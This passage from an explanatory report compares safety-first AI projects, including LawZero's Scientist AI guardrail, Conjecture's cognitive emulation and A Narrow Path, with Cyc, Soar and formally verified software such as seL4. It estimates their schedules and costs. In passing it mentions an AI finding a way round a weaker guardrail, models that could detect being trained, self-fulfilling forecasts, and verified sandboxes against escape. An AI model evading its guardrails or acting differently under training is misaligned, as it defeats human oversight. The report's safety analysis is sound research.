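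LawZero would also train Scientist AI on a fixed set of data, so nothing that happened after people read its answers could affect what it learned. If developers instead rewarded an AI whenever its published forecasts came true, it could learn to make forecasts that bring themselves about. For example, if it forecast a bank's failure, depositors might read the forecast and withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail.

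Neural networks would propose the explanations and estimate the probabilities. People could read the explanations, which would be in ordinary language, but could not fully follow how the networks weighed them. Because the networks would do this work, LawZero doesn't have to enter knowledge by hand as Cyc did, and Cyc's schedule is a poor guide to how long the training would take. The record of older symbolic AI projects is more relevant to the software around the networks, which people would write and check.

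### The chance that an action does harm

One intended use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail that checks another AI's proposed actions before they take effect. Suppose an AI agent that manages a hospital's computers proposes deleting a folder of old files to free up space. Scientist AI would consider different theories about the files, two in this example, and give more weight to the more likely one.

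| Theory | Chance that it is true | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The files are spare copies | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Some are the only copies of patients' records | 10% | 50% | 5% |

The total risk is about 5.1%. If the hospital has set the guardrail to block anything above 1%, the agent cannot delete the files. An AI that considered only the most likely theory would have estimated the risk at 0.1% and allowed the deletion.

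The guardrail also needs a way to determine what counts as harm. In the 2025 design, it checks each action against the plausible readings of a safety rule and blocks the action if the chance of breaking at least one of them is too high. "Do not harm patients", for example, might cover only physical injury or also the loss of their records. This is cautious, but the more readings the AI treats as plausible, the more harmless actions it will block.

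*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares the risk of going ahead with the risk of holding back. Suppose there is a 1% chance that leaving the hospital's disk full would harm a patient. The odds of harm are then about 0.054 if the agent deletes the files and 0.010 if it doesn't, so deleting them makes the odds 5.3 times as high. People have to choose how large an increase the guardrail allows. A guardrail that lets the odds double at most would block the deletion, while one that allows a tenfold increase would permit it. The paper expresses this limit as a difference in log odds.

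ARIA's gatekeeper would have required a proof that a controller was safe, whereas this guardrail relies on a network's estimate. The 2026 paper therefore argues that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous network. To help cause a disaster that requires many coordinated steps, the network would have to underestimate the harm on many questions in just the right way. If it needed 30 such errors and each had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all 30 would be about one in a billion.

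Unlike coin tosses, a network's errors may not be independent. If it misunderstands one kind of cyberattack, it may get all 30 questions wrong for the same reason. To prove their result, Bengio and his colleagues assume that dangerous patterns are rare among the possible networks and that training does not favour them. They give reasons for both assumptions, but somebody would still have to test the assumptions on a real system.

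The paper also acknowledges that the theorem does not cover people who misuse the AI, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For example, if the training data contain no sign of a hazard, the guardrail may miss it. The paper lists what contextualization, the design's first stage, must achieve, but a year after LawZero's launch the published design still had no completed algorithm for it.

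### A deadline from outside the project

The 2025 plan has two parts, which LawZero would pursue at the same time. In the short term, researchers would adapt an existing language model to act as a guardrail. In the long term, they would train a new system from scratch so that it never learned to imitate people. Bengio and his colleagues call this approach "anytime preparedness", because the best version so far would be ready whenever dangerous AI arrived. This is a sensible way to work towards an unknown deadline, but because there is always a best version so far, the project can never be judged late.

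The closest thing to a deadline for a safety-first design comes from the progress of other AI systems. *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (Bengio, 2025), the slides for an October 2025 talk, cites METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI systems can complete, judged by how long the tasks take people. That length had doubled every seven months, and possibly every four months in 2024. Bengio extrapolated that AI would reach human level within five years, or by about 2030. At the slower rate, task length would double between eight and nine times in five years. At the faster rate, the same number of doublings would take less than three years, moving the date to 2028.

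Bengio and his colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, because otherwise that AI might find a way round it. A guardrail that was good enough for the agents of 2026 might be inadequate a year later, so LawZero would also have to keep improving it about as fast as much richer companies improve their agents.

In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said he was "more than ever convinced" that people can build completely trustworthy machines that understand the world very well. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him for its podcast, reports that he thinks agents built this way might be more capable than today's because they would reason better. If so, companies would have less reason to avoid the design. Both remarks are about whether the approach can work, and neither helps much in estimating how long it would take.

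### LawZero's money and results

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that LawZero began with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. That is more than $1.3 million per person-year for a team of that size, or 13 times Cyc's average, so the budget must have been meant to cover many new staff or a lot of computing. A later grant took the total above $35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. In February 2026, Hemmadi reported a plan to grow to more than 200 staff (*Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*).

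In September, LawZero (2026) announced a much larger commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will help pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. If LawZero receives the full amount, it will have about as much as Cyc cost over four decades, before adjusting for inflation. If LawZero employed 200 staff at C$250,000 each per year and spent the same total on computing, the money would last three years.

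So a shortage of money is less likely to explain a delay at LawZero than at OpenCog, at least for the next few years. But LawZero has only recently begun to get the computing power it needs. In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA donated some, which LawZero planned to use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale.

The results on LawZero's research page are papers, and the page gives no dates for the steps in its "multi-step pathway". Besides papers on the design, it lists an experiment on existing language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because an AI might use the same ability to work out that it is being trained, but the experiment does not show that Scientist AI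 can be built.

The adapted guardrail would be the first milestone that outsiders could check. They could give it many proposed actions whose results they already knew. Of the actions it rated as 5% likely to cause harm, about 5% should have done so. It would also need to pass this test on unfamiliar actions, including some designed to fool it.

### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes building "predictably boundable systems", which the company considered far simpler than building an AGI that shares human aims. Conjecture objected mainly to "Magical" end-to-end systems, in which a single AI turns a request into a result by a process nobody understands. It wanted to build AI from steps that people could follow and set limits on.

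A company could use language models and ordinary code together to pay its bills. A language model reads the amount on a bill, and ordinary code compares it with the original order. If they differ, another model drafts a question to the supplier. A fixed rule blocks any payment above £1,000 unless a person approves it. If the code enforcing that rule is correct and nothing can bypass it, the system cannot make a payment above the limit without a person's approval, whatever the models get wrong.

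A system can stay within its limits and still do the job badly. If each step of a 20-step task goes right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole task goes right only 82% of the time. With 100 steps, this falls to 37%, so longer tasks need checks along the way. Some tasks are also much harder than others to divide into steps. No scientist can list the steps in making a discovery the way an accountant can list the steps in paying a bill.

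Of the two designs, this one is closer to the older symbolic projects, because people decide what the parts are and how they fit together. Language models could supply much of the everyday knowledge that Cyc's staff entered by hand, so Cyc's 2,000 person-years would be too high an estimate for that part of the work. Soar, still incomplete after 40 years, is a better comparison for the rest.

Conjecture thought that transformative AI might arrive within a decade. In 2023 it gave few technical details because most other developers were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. Secrecy may have been prudent, but it left outsiders with no good way to judge how much work remained. One reader who replied on the forum LessWrong thought the work would have an impact only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful, because other safety researchers could not add it to their own systems. Another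 thought the proposal was worth trying because it was so different from the rest.

Conjecture later proposed a more practical route on its web page about cognitive emulation. It would train language models for specific tasks, use them "sparingly" as components, and automate real workflows before moving on to harder ones. In December 2024 it published a roadmap for what it now called "cognitive software". The new name suggests a way of writing programs more than an imitation of the human mind, but Conjecture kept the idea of building from understandable parts.

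A completed workflow is a checkable milestone, and customers might pay for it. But like Soar's simulated pilots, it would not show how long general intelligence would take. To show that cognitive software was progressing beyond such products, Conjecture would need evidence that each new workflow took less labour than the last, or that the same components could handle tasks they weren't designed for. Lenat's team planned a similar check on Cyc in 1985.

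### Twenty years for a science of safe design

*A Narrow Path* divides its plan into three phases. In Phase 0, countries would immediately pass laws and set up institutions to prevent the development of AI that people cannot control. In Phase 1, international institutions would stop rivalry between countries or secret projects from undoing those measures. In the last phase, researchers would learn to measure and predict intelligence and to engineer AI that is safe by design. Andrea Miotti, who founded and directs the campaign group ControlAI, discussed the need for a science of intelligence in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*.

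According to the plan's summary, the Phase 0 measures should prevent superintelligence for twenty years if governments carry them out correctly. This figure is not a sum of estimates for the research, so, like Dalrymple's target of less than 15 years, it gives little idea of how much time the science needs.

Political work would also take up part of the 20 years. If governments took five years to set up the institutions and the main research began only then, 15 years would remain. By the formula for slippage, a research programme first expected to take ten years would fit only if its completion date slipped by no more than four months for every year that passed. Between 1990 and 1995, the date by which Cyc was expected to learn to read slipped by two years for every year that passed. Researchers could start before the institutions were ready, but the same calculation shows why a pause needs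 to be much longer than the first estimate of how long the work will take.

A longer pause is harder to maintain. If the restrictions had a 3% chance of failing each year, they would have a 74% chance of lasting ten years but only a 54% chance of lasting twenty. For a 90% chance of lasting twenty years, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.5%. Apart Research's *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems*, an entry from a June 2025 event for finding weaknesses in the plan, concedes that even its own recommendations would not guarantee a twenty-year pause. A reviewer highlighted its point that countries would have too little incentive to join the proposed treaty.

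Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors propose a rival plan with a shorter delay than twenty years. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they want to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Kokotajlo argues that a delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems. This is true of any delay, so it doesn't show whether ten or twenty years would be enough.

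*A Narrow Path* leaves open what kind of AI the researchers would eventually build. If they trained networks towards safer targets, as LawZero hopes to do, they could learn little about the schedule from the older projects. If they tried to build a general intelligence from parts that people design, the comparison would be discouraging, because Cyc and Soar have each had about twice as long as the proposed pause without producing one.

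By late 2026 the pause had not begun. ControlAI has turned the plan's principles into a campaign, described in *The Direct Institutional Plan*. Its supporters first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then inform everyone relevant in the democratic process. Like MIRI since its change of strategy, ControlAI is trying to persuade governments to provide the time. The first milestone is therefore political, a binding ban in at least one major country. The ban would start the twenty years, but it would not show how much of the science researchers could finish in that time.

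## Verified software, where safety-first projects were finished

Some teams have insisted on a proof before trusting their software, and they finished the proof without needing governments to hold back their rivals. The best-known result is seL4, an operating-system kernel that an Australian team proved correct in 2009. A kernel controls the hardware and stops programs from interfering with one another, so a mistake in it can undo every other protection on the computer.

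### What the seL4 team proved

The team wrote a specification of everything the kernel should do, then proved that its C code always follows that specification, a property called functional correctness. This is difficult to prove because the specification describes the kernel more simply than the code does.

Suppose programs A, B and C are waiting for the processor. A specification can describe them as the list A, B, C, while the code might store two pointers with each program, one to the program ahead of it and one to the program behind. When B leaves, the list becomes A, C, and the code has to change a pointer in A and another in C. If the programmer forgets the one in C, the queue is right when read from the front but wrong when read from the back. A tester could easily miss this, but nobody could complete a proof of the code without fixing it, because the proof has to show that the pointers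 match the list after every operation, whatever was in the queue before.

According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor). The original proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C. People wrote the proof's 200,000 lines by hand, and a program called Isabelle checked them. The team had to assume that the hardware, the assembly code, the start-up code and the compiler, which turns C into machine code, all worked correctly.

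Later work removed some of these assumptions. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a proof that the kernel's machine code correctly implements its C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. The team also proved that the kernel enforces its rules about what each program may use and how information may flow between programs.

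The work continues because new features and new processors need new proofs. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the seL4 proofs, finished verifying the kernel's largest new feature on one type of processor in June 2026, after years of effort. The feature lets critical and less critical tasks share a computer, as they might in a car. In August the company completed the security proofs for another type of processor. In 2009, then, the team had finished verifying only one version of the kernel against one specification. None of the AI projects has met such a strict completion criterion for its main goal.

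### A compiler and a helicopter

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it compiles. Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that any safety property engineers prove about the source code therefore also holds for the machine code. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) puts the work at 4 person-years and 50,000 lines of Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq.

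Outside researchers tested the CompCert compiler with Csmith, a tool that looks for cases where compilers produce wrong code. According to their study, which the seL4 project's website quotes, they ran Csmith on CompCert for about six years of processor time. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors.

Acceptance in aviation took much longer. According to CompCert's website, the software company AbsInt qualified the compiler in March 2026 for a new flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft, with guidance from Airbus. For the first time, developers of critical flight software could count using the compiler towards certification. The qualification, described there as a huge effort, came 15 years after the Csmith result.

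HACMS, the military programme that later encouraged ARIA's turn to cybersecurity, gave verified software a more hostile test. DARPA began the programme in 2012, and one of its vehicles was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. In 2015 DARPA let a red team into one part of the helicopter's computer system and gave the team six weeks to reach the flight controls, but it failed. The engineers couldn't verify all the software on board, so they used seL4 to isolate the rest. An attacker who took over the camera software, for example, would be stuck there. The result doesn't prove that no attack exists, but the red team began with more access than a real enemy could usually expect.

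### What a million lines would cost

Trustworthy Systems puts the whole seL4 project at about 25 person-years, including design, documentation and coding. The usual figure for the proof alone is about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, or 435 lines per person-year. At that rate, proving a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years, slightly more than Cyc has used in four decades.

Only about 12 person-years went into verifying this particular kernel. Much of the remaining effort produced tools and methods that other projects could use, so the answer depends on whether one counts that work.

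| Effort counted | Lines of C counted | Person-years | Lines per person-year | Person-years for a million lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the proof work | 8,700 | 20 | 435 | 2,300 |
| The whole project | 7,500 (verified only) | 25 | 300 | 3,300 |
| Verification of this kernel only | 7,500 (verified only) | 12 | 625 | 1,600 |

All three rows scale effort in proportion to the amount of code. Effort may grow faster than that, because a larger program has more parts that can affect one another. A million lines is about 115 times the size of seL4, so if effort grew with the square of the size, the 20 person-years would become about 264,000. The seL4 team also designed the kernel to make the proof manageable, which the builders of most large programs did not do. But a program made of well-separated parts could take less effort than the table shows, especially if many parts were alike.

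Lines of proof may be a steadier measure than lines of code. The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year and Leroy about 12,500. But two projects are a small sample, and nobody can know how long a proof will be before the specification is written. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues treat estimating verification effort as a research problem.

### Why these projects could finish

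Specialists could read and discuss the whole seL4 specification. The kernel also had a fixed set of operations that programs could call, and the proof did not have to describe the people using the computer or what they wanted. Isabelle could check whether the proof was complete, so nobody had to judge how nearly the kernel "approached" correctness, as Laird has to do with Soar's capabilities.

The builders of a general AI could use the same proof checkers, but they would have no comparable specification or boundary, because people will ask the AI to do things its builders never considered. Engineers could prove that the program running a neural network does its arithmetic correctly, and that program can be fairly short. But the proof would not show whether the network gives good advice, which depends on its billions of weights. Symbolic AI is easier to check because people can read its rules,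 but a proof that Soar applies its rules correctly would not show that TacAir-Soar's 8,000 rules are right about flying.

A more modest possibility is to prove that the system around an AI is safe. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small teaching kernel. They proved that when a user runs an unknown program in a sandbox, a restricted area from which it can't damage the rest of the system, the kernel stays intact and the next restart goes as specified, whatever the program does. Until that restart, the program may print anything on the screen.

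Similarly, if a general AI ran in a verified sandbox, the proof could rule out whole classes of escape through software, but it would not restrict what the AI told people.

### How much faster AI makes the proofs

seL4 and CompCert took a lot of work because people wrote the proofs by hand. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

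In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, university researcher Paraskevopoulou (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to verify one stage of CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq. Human experts had taken several months to verify a closely related stage. With human guidance but no human-written proofs, Claude finished in about 96 hours, and its proof was nearly 50% longer than theirs. If "several months" means three to six, Claude's verification was 20 to 45 times as fast.

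That probably overstates the gain for a new problem, because Claude used the human proof as a template and the new proof covers only programs that eventually stop. But Claude also recognised that the old method for programs that run forever would not carry over, and proved this with a counterexample. An earlier attempt to do the new proof by hand had stalled because the proof was complex and there was too little time.

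Kaashoek and Zeldovich's work on xv6 is closer to seL4. They verified the 6,657-line kernel with Claude in 102 days, including the time to develop their method. If both of them worked on it full time, that is about 0.56 person-years, or 11,900 lines per person-year, which is 27 times the rate for seL4.

The two proofs establish different things. The xv6 proof goes down to the machine code and covers several processors working at once, and xv6 wasn't designed with verification in mind. But the proof doesn't show that programs will keep making progress or that information can't leak from one program to another. It runs to 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel, compared with about 27 for seL4. The length matters less than it would have in 2009, because the checker checks the proof and people don't have to read it.

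Two projects from November 2026 suggest the same conclusion. In *SafeJIT* (2026), one researcher guided AI agents that took four weeks to build and verify a small just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine code while it runs. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), one expert and a group of agents moved CompCert from Rocq to Lean, another proof assistant, in about six weeks. Leroy's 4 person-years are about 35 times as long, but he had to invent the proof that the agents translated.

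Computing time can become the new delay. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), which tests AI on seL4's proofs, reports that a single step in one part of those proofs takes more than a minute to process. An agent would need about 17 hours to try a thousand such steps one after another.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

The largest effort so far covers far more code but proves much less about it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use).

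The researchers started from fuzz tests, which run a piece of code on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a claim that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, and Claude had to prove it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test calls a library, and that the work took a few weeks. Claude could not prove some other targets.

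The Russian site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, 900 times as many as for seL4. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. The proofs assume that each program is self-contained and does one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor. They don't cover faulty hardware or problems caused by several parts of a program running at once.

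These proofs needed very little new specification, which helps explain the speed. "Does not crash" means the same for a library that reads images as for one that reads text, and the fuzz tests already specified how to call each library. But a calendar library could accept 30 February as a date and still never crash. To rule that out, somebody would have to specify how a calendar works, and to match the seL4 proof, they would have to specify everything else the library does. The project shows that AI can prove a simple property of a great deal of code, but its cost per line is not directly comparable with seL4's.

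### Language models as rule writers

Language models can now write rules like Cyc's in seconds, but a proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a small example in which researchers gave an AI system the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system translated the claim into Lean but restricted x to whole numbers from zero upwards, none of which satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

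Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing what AI can't yet do alone, but several experiments support their view. In one, an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. 89.5% of them passed Lean's basic checks, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, language models described real software in a formal language called TLA+. Their descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code. When asked to describe one program, Claude essentially reproduced the specification in the research paper the program was based on.

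None of these experiments involved common sense, but the task is similar to writing rules for Cyc. At Lenat's 80 minutes per rule, writing a million rules by hand would take about 670 person-years. Suppose instead that a language model drafts them, 30% are wrong, and people spend five minutes checking each rule. The checking takes 42 person-years. If the checkers catch three-quarters of the errors and rewrite those rules by hand, the rewriting takes another 150. The total is about 190 person-years, so the work goes 3.5 times as fast, but 75,000 wrong rules remain.

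The error rates in this example are based roughly on the experiments. About 30% of the mathematical statements passed Lean's checks but were not faithful, and in a separate study, language models judging specifications missed a quarter of the faulty ones. Better models will make fewer mistakes, and could help with the rewriting too. A knowledge base, though, has no equivalent of Isabelle. Cyc might detect that a new rule contradicts an old one. But if a model added the rule that nurses rarely work at night, and nothing else in Cyc concerned nurses' hours, only a person or an outside source could show that the rule was wrong.

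### Deciding what to prove

The recent projects show that AI has not yet taken over the design of specifications. Kaashoek and Zeldovich left the proofs to Claude but were heavily involved in designing the specifications and the layers of the argument. Their instructions were about three times as long as their paper. In *CompCert4Lean*, by contrast, only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction, and nearly 90% were about coordinating the work. There was little left to decide because CompCert already had a specification that its users accepted.

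*AlphaProof Code*, a Google DeepMind paper by Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), reports that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the security of the messaging app Signal's code. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and define "secure". An agent drafted the specifications under human guidance. At a hundred lines an hour, one person could read the trusted lines in 260 hours, but reading the proofs would take more than 30 years of full-time work.

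Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company translated a research paper's claims into Lean. The definitions and theorem statements took more human effort than the proofs, and the team spent most of its time revising Claude's definitions until people could read them. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026), which compares several such projects, suggests that AI agents work best when a checker tests each small change and people review the meaning.

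SafeJIT is a partial exception, because an agent wrote its specifications as well as its proofs. This may become common for software whose purpose is already clear. Sometimes an existing program can serve as the standard. OpenNET reports that Anthropic's project also produced a verified interpreter for part of the programming language Python. The project compared the interpreter with ordinary Python on more than 1.7 million random programs, and the results matched 99.95% of the time. A new general AI can't be checked this way, because nobody has a trustworthy one to compare it with.

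The work that AI doesn't speed up soon dominates the schedule. Suppose a team repeated seL4, which took 25 person-years, with AI that made the 20 person-years of proof work 27 times as fast and left the other five unchanged. The total would fall to about 5.7 person-years, making the whole project only 4.4 times as fast. If deciding what to prove took half of a project's time, even instant proofs could at most halve the total. A safety-first team should therefore estimate its specification work separately and apply the speed-ups from these experiments only to the proofs.

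## What the projects have in common and where they differ

Six of the projects have run long enough to compare with their plans.

| Project | Start | First stated end date | Completion criterion | Latest forecast | Main funders | Pivots | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | 1984 | 1993 | An encyclopedia entered by hand, then learning by reading | 2011 (given in 2001); "95% primed" in 2015 | Technology companies, US agencies, customers | New customers in 1996 and about 2016, same goal | About 30 million assertions; systems for banks, a hospital and terrorism analysts |
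| Soar | About 1982 | None | None | Human-level robots not for many years (given in 2005) | US military research agencies | None | Simulated pilots; robots that learn from instruction |
| ACT-R | 1976, as ACT | None | None | None | US Navy research office, education funders | None | A theory of memory and skill; algebra tutors |
| OpenCog | 2008 | 2019–2021 | Human-level AGI, undefined | 2029, for AGI by anyone | Singularity Institute, Hong Kong grants, token buyers | None, but a full rewrite from 2020 | A knowledge graph, a programming language, some use in genomics and robotics |
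| MIRI | 2000 | 2010 | Superhuman AI; none for the later theory | No date | Open Philanthropy, private donors | Theory in 2002, new foundations in 2017, policy in 2024 | Theorems, including logical induction |
| Safeguarded AI | 2024 | 2027–28 | Safeguarded AI in practical use | November 2027, for security software | British government | AI training dropped in 2025, cybersecurity from 2026 | Theory; tools still in development |

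Cyc, OpenCog and MIRI all missed their first end dates. Safeguarded AI has not yet reached its end date, and LawZero's Scientist AI and Conjecture's cognitive emulation, which are younger, have never had one. The evidence on delays therefore comes from the first three projects.

### Starting again

The Cyc team replaced its way of representing knowledge about six years into the project. OpenCog's developers began their rewrite 12 years after the first release, and Anderson made major revisions to his theory every 5 to 10 years. Each time, the old design couldn't support something its builders had come to want, such as statements about beliefs in Cyc or fast links to neural networks in OpenCog. The builders kept what they had learned but had to redo much of the work.

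Rewrites also get harder as a project ages. Kotseruba and Tsotsos point out that a team needs years to build even the basic parts of a cognitive architecture, which makes later changes harder. The projects in their survey were about 15 years old on average. They add that teams often documented structural changes poorly, so rewrites may be more common than the published histories suggest.

Soar is an exception to this pattern because its researchers largely kept their design and added memories and kinds of learning to it. Soar is still unfinished, so rewrites can't be the whole reason these projects take so long. MIRI had almost no software to rewrite, but it replaced its research plans.

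### Products along the way

Soar's simulated pilots and ACT-R's algebra tutors were useful products, but they did not achieve the larger goal. This is common across the field. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found more than 900 practical projects built on their 84 architectures, an average of about 11 each. More than a third of the projects reproduced psychological experiments, and nearly a quarter involved robots.

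Most of the 84 architectures needed a separate model, group of settings or knowledge base for each new task, so success at one task added little to the next. Having many applications therefore did not necessarily bring an architecture closer to general intelligence. SPA, an architecture made of simulated neurons, was one of the few that could switch between tasks, and it performed eight unrelated ones without a reset.

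Cyc carried some knowledge from one job to another. MIT Technology Review describes how Cyc spotted a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, and Cyc applied the general rule that people who sit together know each other. But Cycorp's staff still had to interview experts and read through documents for each customer.

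Of these projects, only Cyc delivered products while its target date for general intelligence slipped. Soar and ACT-R had no such date, and OpenCog's date slipped although it had delivered few products. The seL4 project aimed from the start to build a limited product, a verified kernel.

### Who the work was for

Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* names the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among Cyc's customers. They wanted help preventing terrorism, detecting insider trading and streamlining databases, and none was paying for a machine that could learn by reading. OpenCog had a similar problem because its token buyers were paying for a decentralised network.

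Soar and ACT-R avoided much of this pressure because separate companies sold the simulated pilots and the algebra tutors. MIRI had no customers, yet it changed direction more often than any other project in the table. Its leaders were responding to their own forecasts and results, so a safety-first team can't keep its plan stable just by finding patient donors.

A new project may well face the same pressure as Cyc. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified 72 active AGI projects, about half of them in private companies. Many aimed to sell AGI as a product, though few gave profit as a goal.

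### Changing the goal before the date arrives

By 1995 Lenat had replaced Cyc's encyclopedia target with a target of a million axioms, which Cyc had already reached. Safeguarded AI kept its end date but changed its goal from an AI controller to verified security software.

These are the only two clear cases, and Safeguarded AI changed its goal about halfway through its schedule rather than at the end. MIRI dropped its 2010 target eight years before that date. Goertzel decided only after OpenCog's dates had passed that general intelligence needed no crisp definition. Soar and ACT-R had no deadlines.

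How openly a team changes its goal matters more than when it changes it. ARIA announced its decisions and gave reasons, so outsiders can treat the new programme separately from the old one. Readers of Lenat's 1995 report could not work out how far Cyc was behind its original plan.

### The bitter lesson

The patterns show how the projects slipped, but not why. The most discouraging explanation is that the method could never have worked. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, makes the most famous case for this view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), drawing on 70 years of AI research.

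His argument starts from the falling price of computation. Computing power seems roughly fixed over a typical research project, so researchers improve their programs by adding what they know about the subject. This helps immediately and is satisfying, but the added knowledge complicates the program and makes it harder to use the much greater computing power that arrives later. Simpler programs that rely on search and learning then overtake it.

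Sutton's examples come from chess, Go, speech and vision. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 depended on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that people should build only methods that let a machine discover them.

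If Sutton is right, a hand-built system should make good early progress and then level off, even with more money, while a system with less built-in knowledge passes it. Cyc fits this prediction well. Its staff kept adding assertions, but it never learned to read by itself, and language models did. OpenCog fits less well because Goertzel wanted it to learn most of its knowledge. But he designed its kinds of memory and reasoning by hand, and Sutton also warns against building in "how we think we think."

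TacAir-Soar and seL4 show that hand-built systems can succeed when the subject has clear limits. Sutton's lesson also has little to do with MIRI, whose researchers were trying to prove theorems rather than fill a machine with human knowledge. And the contests he cites rewarded performance. They did not test whether anyone could understand the winning program or prove it safe, and those are the reasons for choosing a safety-first design.

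### Replies to Sutton

Some researchers still hope that symbolic systems will catch up. *SMTB* (2026), a paper on a faster way for programs to find analogies, argues that such systems often learn considerably faster than reinforcement learning does and produce knowledge that people can read. It notes that software tools such as PyTorch and TensorFlow helped neural networks advance, and suggests that the right tools could do the same for symbolic systems.

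This is possible, but neural networks made their breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, before either tool was available. Better tools then sped up a method that already worked. Cyc's programmers wrote more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules without a comparable breakthrough.

Other replies accept most of Sutton's argument but defend a smaller role for human knowledge. *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that people still need their knowledge to design AI systems, make them interpretable and set ethical guidelines. That is also true of neural networks, since people designed the transformer, which underlies today's language models. But designing a machine that learns is a much smaller job than writing down what it should know.

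*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) agrees with Sutton about built-in knowledge but treats specialisation as a separate matter. An AI can specialise in one kind of task and still learn how to do it from data. The simulated pilots may therefore have succeeded more because their task was narrow than because their rules were hand-written.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives the reply most relevant to safety. It concedes that experts have "painstakingly hand-engineered" most cognitive architectures over many years, and that most of these explain only a few psychological phenomena. It still recommends building better ones because engineers can inspect and verify each module separately. Sutton's examples don't count against this advantage, but they suggest that a team wanting both readable parts and leading performance will have a harder job than a team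 wanting only one.

The old designs may also be useful to developers of language-model agents. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares ten cognitive architectures with modern software that lets language models remember, plan and use tools. Fan and Lan found many similar mechanisms, which modern developers had often arrived at independently. For instance, modern agents do parts of what Soar does at an impasse, but Fan and Lan found none that carried out the whole process, from creating a subgoal to storing a new rule.

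Only experiments could show whether copying Soar more closely would make agents better. But the independent reinvention of Soar's ideas is some evidence that its designers had identified real problems. They may have been right about how to organise a mind but wrong to expect that people could supply enough of its knowledge by hand.

### Was it the money?

A lack of money was probably not the main constraint on these projects. Cyc cost about $200 million and still failed to reach the stage of learning by reading. MIRI gave up its main research programme while it had millions of dollars a year. A lack of money is a plausible explanation only for OpenCog's delays, and its rewrite ran late even after the token sale.

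The wider field gives a rough comparison. According to Fitzgerald and colleagues, the four largest AGI projects in 2020 were DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, and the largest projects had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest. DeepMind and OpenAI later used neural networks to develop some of the world's leading AI systems. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project concentrated on modelling the brain and produced no AGI. These two projects suggest that money can't make up for the lack of a working method, though it clearly helps a team that has one.

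### Did anyone define the target?

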